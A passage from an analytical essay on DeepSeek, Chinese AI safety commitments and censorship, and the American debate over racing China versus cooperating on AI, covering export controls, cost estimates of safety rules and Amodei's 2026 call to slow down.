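One critic called the article highly misleading because the second round was only the industry alliance's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet. The critic added that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first round. Concordia AI reported that five new companies had joined the original 17 and none had left, which lends the critic some support. DeepSeek's absence from the second round is therefore weak evidence of a lax safety culture. But the disclosures were too vague to show that DeepSeek had done what it promised,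 and the critic's objection does not affect the article's main point that the field is immature.

Comparisons show a gap between what American and Chinese companies publish about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) covers five American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, although it was unclear how much two of them had put into practice. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese AI developer to sign at the summit. AI Frontiers found that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

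The American companies are a low standard for comparison, though. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, the best grade in its AI Safety Index.

Chinese companies also differ from one another, as CAISI's tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 showed. Moonshot, another Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This method suits open-weight models because users can remove refusals fairly easily, but would have to teach the model any material left out of its training.

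Visitors to Chinese labs have also met people who follow Western safety work. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trained AI agents said they took some cues on safety from METR, an American organisation that tests what AI models can do.

DeepSeek's conduct therefore can't show what safety culture is like across China. The evidence from 2025 supports the narrower claim that Chinese companies as a group published less about catastrophic risks than the leading American ones. By late 2026, both DeepSeek and Moonshot had done things that companies in a uniformly careless industry would not do.

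### Censorship is a different kind of safety

China is hard to judge partly because its officials use "safety" to mean more than one thing. Singer and colleagues found that Chinese institutions tested models for risks ranging from helping someone make dangerous chemicals to producing text that harmed the country's image. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) responded to Singer's hopes for a consensus by warning that the Communist Party's political goals remain central. It argued that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

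Mowshowitz noted reports that DeepSeek's models had become more censorious in May 2025, but this didn't seem to extend to requests for plans to build dangerous devices. Counting every refusal as a sign of safety would therefore overstate DeepSeek's concern for safety, because some refusals serve to protect the Chinese Communist Party.

R1 was censored most strictly on DeepSeek's website, though testers disagreed about how much censorship was built into the downloadable model. The difference may arise because China, according to the visitors' account, restricts how companies use models in software and services but doesn't regulate the models directly.

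Since the Party can't filter downloaded copies, Mowshowitz predicted that Beijing would not let DeepSeek keep publishing the weights of ever stronger models.

Nothing in DeepSeek's 2026 releases supports this yet. DeepSeek published V4's weights in April under the permissive MIT licence, and in July it published the weights of an updated V4 Flash, the smaller version. In August it offered a new V4 Pro only through its online service at first. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, couldn't tell whether DeepSeek would release the weights, but it soon did.

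The December policy could slow such releases, but DeepSeek presented it as a way to keep publishing weights while managing the risks. The red lines it borrowed concern hazards like weapons and loss of control, whereas Mowshowitz predicted that the Party would step in to protect its own power. His prediction had no date, however, and he was thinking of models much closer to AGI. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, so Beijing has not yet had to decide whether to let a Chinese company release the weights of the world's most capable model.

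## How DeepSeek was used to argue for racing China or for cooperating with it

Many Americans concluded from R1 that China was close behind the United States in AI. Some thought the country could no longer slow down for safety without a Chinese company taking the lead. Others thought it would need some kind of agreement with China, because it could no longer count on having a lead. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, warned that much of the commentary on DeepSeek came from people's broader policy agendas.

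### The case for racing

If a careless company is only a few months behind a careful one, the careful company may lose its lead by slowing down. David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI, used R1 to make a blunt version of this argument, writing that Trump had been right to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

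R1 is poor evidence that Biden's executive order held American AI companies back. They had worked under the order for more than a year, and in that time OpenAI released o1, which DeepSeek then matched. Mowshowitz thought Sacks was deeply confused about what the rules did and how American regulation compared with China's.

Amodei made a more careful case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He told ChinaTalk that he wrote it because people who had just started paying attention were getting basic things wrong. They saw a cheap Chinese model and didn't know that costs had been falling for years.

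Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it resembled, and he put it about a factor of two behind them. A training cost about eight times lower would therefore have been normal. He expected companies to spend any savings on better models, so cheaper training would not reduce demand for chips.

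Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would have enough chips. If China did too, he argued, it could put more of its talent and money into military uses and might take the lead in everything. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last by using it to help build better AI.

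Amodei wanted stricter export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips didn't change his mind, since many were types the United States still allowed or had banned only after they shipped.

Amodei called DeepSeek's staff "smart, curious researchers" and said he didn't see them as adversaries. He objected to the authoritarian government they answer to, so DeepSeek's poor safety record adds little to his argument, which would still apply if the record were better.

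The podcaster Nathan Labenz pointed out that Amodei's essay uses the word "control" only about exports and never uses the word "safety". He counted 24 uses of "control", but the published text has 23, including those in the title, a heading and the footnotes. Amodei had written about the dangers of AI elsewhere, but in this essay he recommended gaining a lead over China that would last because AI would help build smarter AI. He didn't discuss whether people could keep that process under control.

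Mowshowitz supported the export controls but found the rhetoric "rather alarming and deeply disappointing" coming from the head of a company founded to keep people safe. He also doubted that the world would divide neatly into two blocs, since several American and Chinese labs might compete with one another and governments might not control any of them.

Other critics thought the export controls were a mistake. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be speeding up Chinese AI by pushing engineers to do more with less computing power. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's inventiveness. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, had said a few months earlier that access to chips was what limited the company. Scarcity may well have made DeepSeek more efficient, but Liang evidently thought that more chips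 would have helped it more.

### The case for coordination

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety drew a different lesson from R1: "Any AI strategy that depends on a lasting U.S. lead is fragile." An American company might plan to reach AGI first and then stop to make sure the AGI is safe. If its nearest rival is eight months behind, it has at most eight months to do this, and it may not know how large its lead is. Mowshowitz agreed that such plans were fragile, especially if they included no way to keep the lead.

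A race can also make everyone less careful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to R1 by saying it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promising to bring some releases forward. Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions. Altman had said only that OpenAI would go faster, and nothing he said shows that it skipped any checks. But testing time is an obvious thing to cut when a company moves a release forward.

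Mowshowitz's slogan for cooperation was "Pick Up the Phone", meaning that the American government should talk to China's about the dangers they share. He took DeepSeek's signature on the December 2024 safety commitments as a good sign that agreements were possible. He also expected the Chinese Communist Party to object to an open AGI, so he thought the United States might not even need to raise the issue with China.

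He wrote that cooperation with China had already been necessary before R1 but was "not all that tractable". For the time being, he wanted the United States to learn more about what its own large labs were training and to lay the groundwork for international cooperation. R1 made all of this more urgent but hardly changed his recommendations, and he told readers that the lack of change should make them suspicious.

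### Two opposite mistakes

Mowshowitz feared that the United States would make one of two opposite mistakes. One was to panic, as it had over the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The country would then rush to build AGI before China without any plan for how people would stay alive and in charge afterwards. He called this "the biggest danger of all".

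The other mistake, in Mowshowitz's view, would be for the United States to drop its export controls because DeepSeek had done so well despite them, or to decide that American companies should publish their best models too. He thought this would give up the country's advantage in chips and make it harder for anyone to control what came next.

He supported both export controls and talks, which serve the same purpose. Controls slow a rival down without requiring American labs to speed up, and a larger lead gives those labs more time to be careful and governments more time to reach an agreement. But Chinese officials see the controls as hostile, which may make them less willing to talk. He also wanted to let in more skilled immigrants, so that engineers like DeepSeek's might work in America.

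Mowshowitz conceded that racing might be reasonable, and that "What choice do we have?" would be a fair question, in one situation. DeepSeek would need a clear path to AGI and would have to intend to publish it at once. China would have to allow this, and the United States would have to be unable to stop it or make a deal.

In December 2025, even Teortaxes, an admirer of DeepSeek, didn't expect it to be the first to build AGI, though he thought it would probably be the first to publish it. Even if an American company won the race, DeepSeek could still publish its own AGI some months later. By then, the United States would need either a working defence or an agreement with China.

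Writers who borrowed the language of racing could easily be read as endorsing a race, even when their advice was conditional. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Mowshowitz complained that the American government was determined to lose the race in the name of winning it. He wrote that if winning was the priority, the country should at least try to win. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this was a "bizarre pair of claims" and an example of a common mistake in the AI safety community.

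### The argument on LessWrong

In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a LessWrong user accused the community of underestimating China and then refusing to admit it. The user quoted Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the race to AGI, as once saying that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. The user also asked how many people had supported a pause because they thought only Western labs mattered, and suggested that less careful development in China was now the most likely route to disaster.

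One commenter agreed that people had been wrong about China's abilities, but pointed out that this doesn't show that a Western slowdown would be useless. The idea that it would be useless was the poster's own theory about what China would do. Another commenter called the Chinese threat "a self-fulfilling prophecy" and later conceded that China had more good AI companies than they had realised, but having strong companies doesn't prove that China would refuse a deal.

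Leahy, who had warned against talking a race into existence, replied that only Americans had been stoking the race when he made that remark. Others had since joined it. Another commenter thought American racing was the greater danger, since American companies had far more resources and openly aimed for AGI, while China was following. A third said DeepSeek was not evidence that "China" was racing, because a national race would involve something like moving a large share of the country's chips into government projects. But this commenter also thought DeepSeek had made the Chinese Communist Party more interested in AGI.

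There is some evidence that Americans promoted the idea of a race for their own benefit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alex Karp of Palantir and Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, warned about China while their companies were winning defence contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case. But China had made leadership in AI a national goal by 2018, so American talk about DeepSeek can't have created that ambition. The talk may have helped turn a general ambition to lead in AI into a more specific interest in AGI.

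The poster's best reply was that China was only one of many possible builders of advanced AI, so proving that China meant no harm wouldn't help much if any one of them could ruin everyone. That is a good objection to relying on China's restraint, but it also applies to racing China, because the winner would still have to deal with the other builders.

The commenter who called the threat self-fulfilling linked to an older post, *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?* (Sourbut, 2023). Oliver Sourbut had complained to the Center for AI Safety about a sentence in its newsletter that described "China" as trying to keep its access to chips by smuggling them, buying ones just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. The wording treats smugglers, companies and the state as one actor with one plan. Sourbut thought such language encouraged a conflict-oriented mindset.

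Looking back, he still thought cooperation was realistic, though far from certain. He pointed to the Bletchley Declaration of late 2023, in which the United States, China and other countries recognised that developers of the most advanced AI had a special responsibility for its safety. He thought that if one bloc's AI destroyed everything, that bloc would lose too.

### What safety rules would cost

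In November 2025, Scott Alexander assumed that the United States and China were in a race and asked how much safety rules would slow America down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from his estimate that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years.

The rules then under discussion mostly required large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for catastrophic abilities. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already did such testing, spent an estimated $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander assumed that testing would cost a large company $25 million, which is at most 0.1% of the $25–75 billion he assumed for training a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the total closer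 to 1%, and he added another 1% for possible future rules.

He compared this with projections from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026:

| Situation | American computing power relative to China's |
|---|---|
| Existing total | 10 times |
| Existing total, if safety rules add 2% to training costs | In effect, 9.8 times |
| Added in 2026, without smuggling | 31 times |
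| Added in 2026, with smuggling at the usual rate | 10 times |
| Added in 2026, if America sells China advanced chips | About 2 times |

Chip sales would therefore matter far more than safety rules. Alexander pointed out that Sacks opposed the rules because of China while trying to weaken the export controls. He also thought some safety measures might help America compete. Better security would protect models from Chinese spies as well as from rogue AI. Chips that report their location would help catch smugglers and, one day, help check that countries were following a treaty.

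His figures are rough, but even if safety rules cost ten times what he thought, they would reduce a tenfold advantage only to about eightfold. His estimate covers testing and paperwork but not a deliberate slowdown, which he discussed mainly as something both countries would agree to.

### How large the gap was

The arguments for racing China and for cooperating with it both depended on how far behind China was. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, Mowshowitz later estimated the gap at eight months. His estimate and CAISI's for V4 Pro both fall within Amodei's range.

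An eight-month lag was much shorter than people had assumed before R1, but much longer than the headlines suggested that January. It was also shorter than the one to two years that Alexander inferred from computing power, probably in part because followers can copy methods that the leaders had to discover.

The gap didn't shrink steadily after R1. DeepSeek itself acknowledged in its V3.2 paper that open models had been falling further behind closed ones.

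Mowshowitz found DeepSeek's V3.2 less useful in practice than its benchmark scores implied, so such scores can make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. But even an eight-month American lead is too short for a safety plan that needs a year.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up. The first risk he listed was losing control of AI systems, which his essay on DeepSeek had not mentioned.

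Amodei's position on China had changed much less. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei still wanted Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. In a paper on how the contest with China might look in 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power.

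Amodei was now arguing for export controls for a reason closer to Mowshowitz's, which was that a lead protected by the controls would give American companies room to slow down. China's commerce ministry responded with the Cold War comparison in Stan's headline. The response shows why it is hard to combine controls with talks, since the American proposal for restraint came with a demand to keep China behind.

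Americans attacked the plan from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, used the argument for racing China against Amodei. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States couldn't just stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asked how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

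Others put more weight on international agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, the think tank whose projections Alexander had used, then recommended that the government use its existing AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. Mowshowitz had not counted on even a dialogue in January 2025, though a dialogue falls far short of a deal that either side could verify.

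A deliberate slowdown could reduce the American lead far more than the rules whose effect Alexander had estimated. For example, if American companies waited two months before starting each new generation of models, a single wait would use up a quarter of an eight-month lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies learn from American releases and would have less to copy if those came more slowly. But the losses would add up with each wait, and the United States would eventually need China to wait too.
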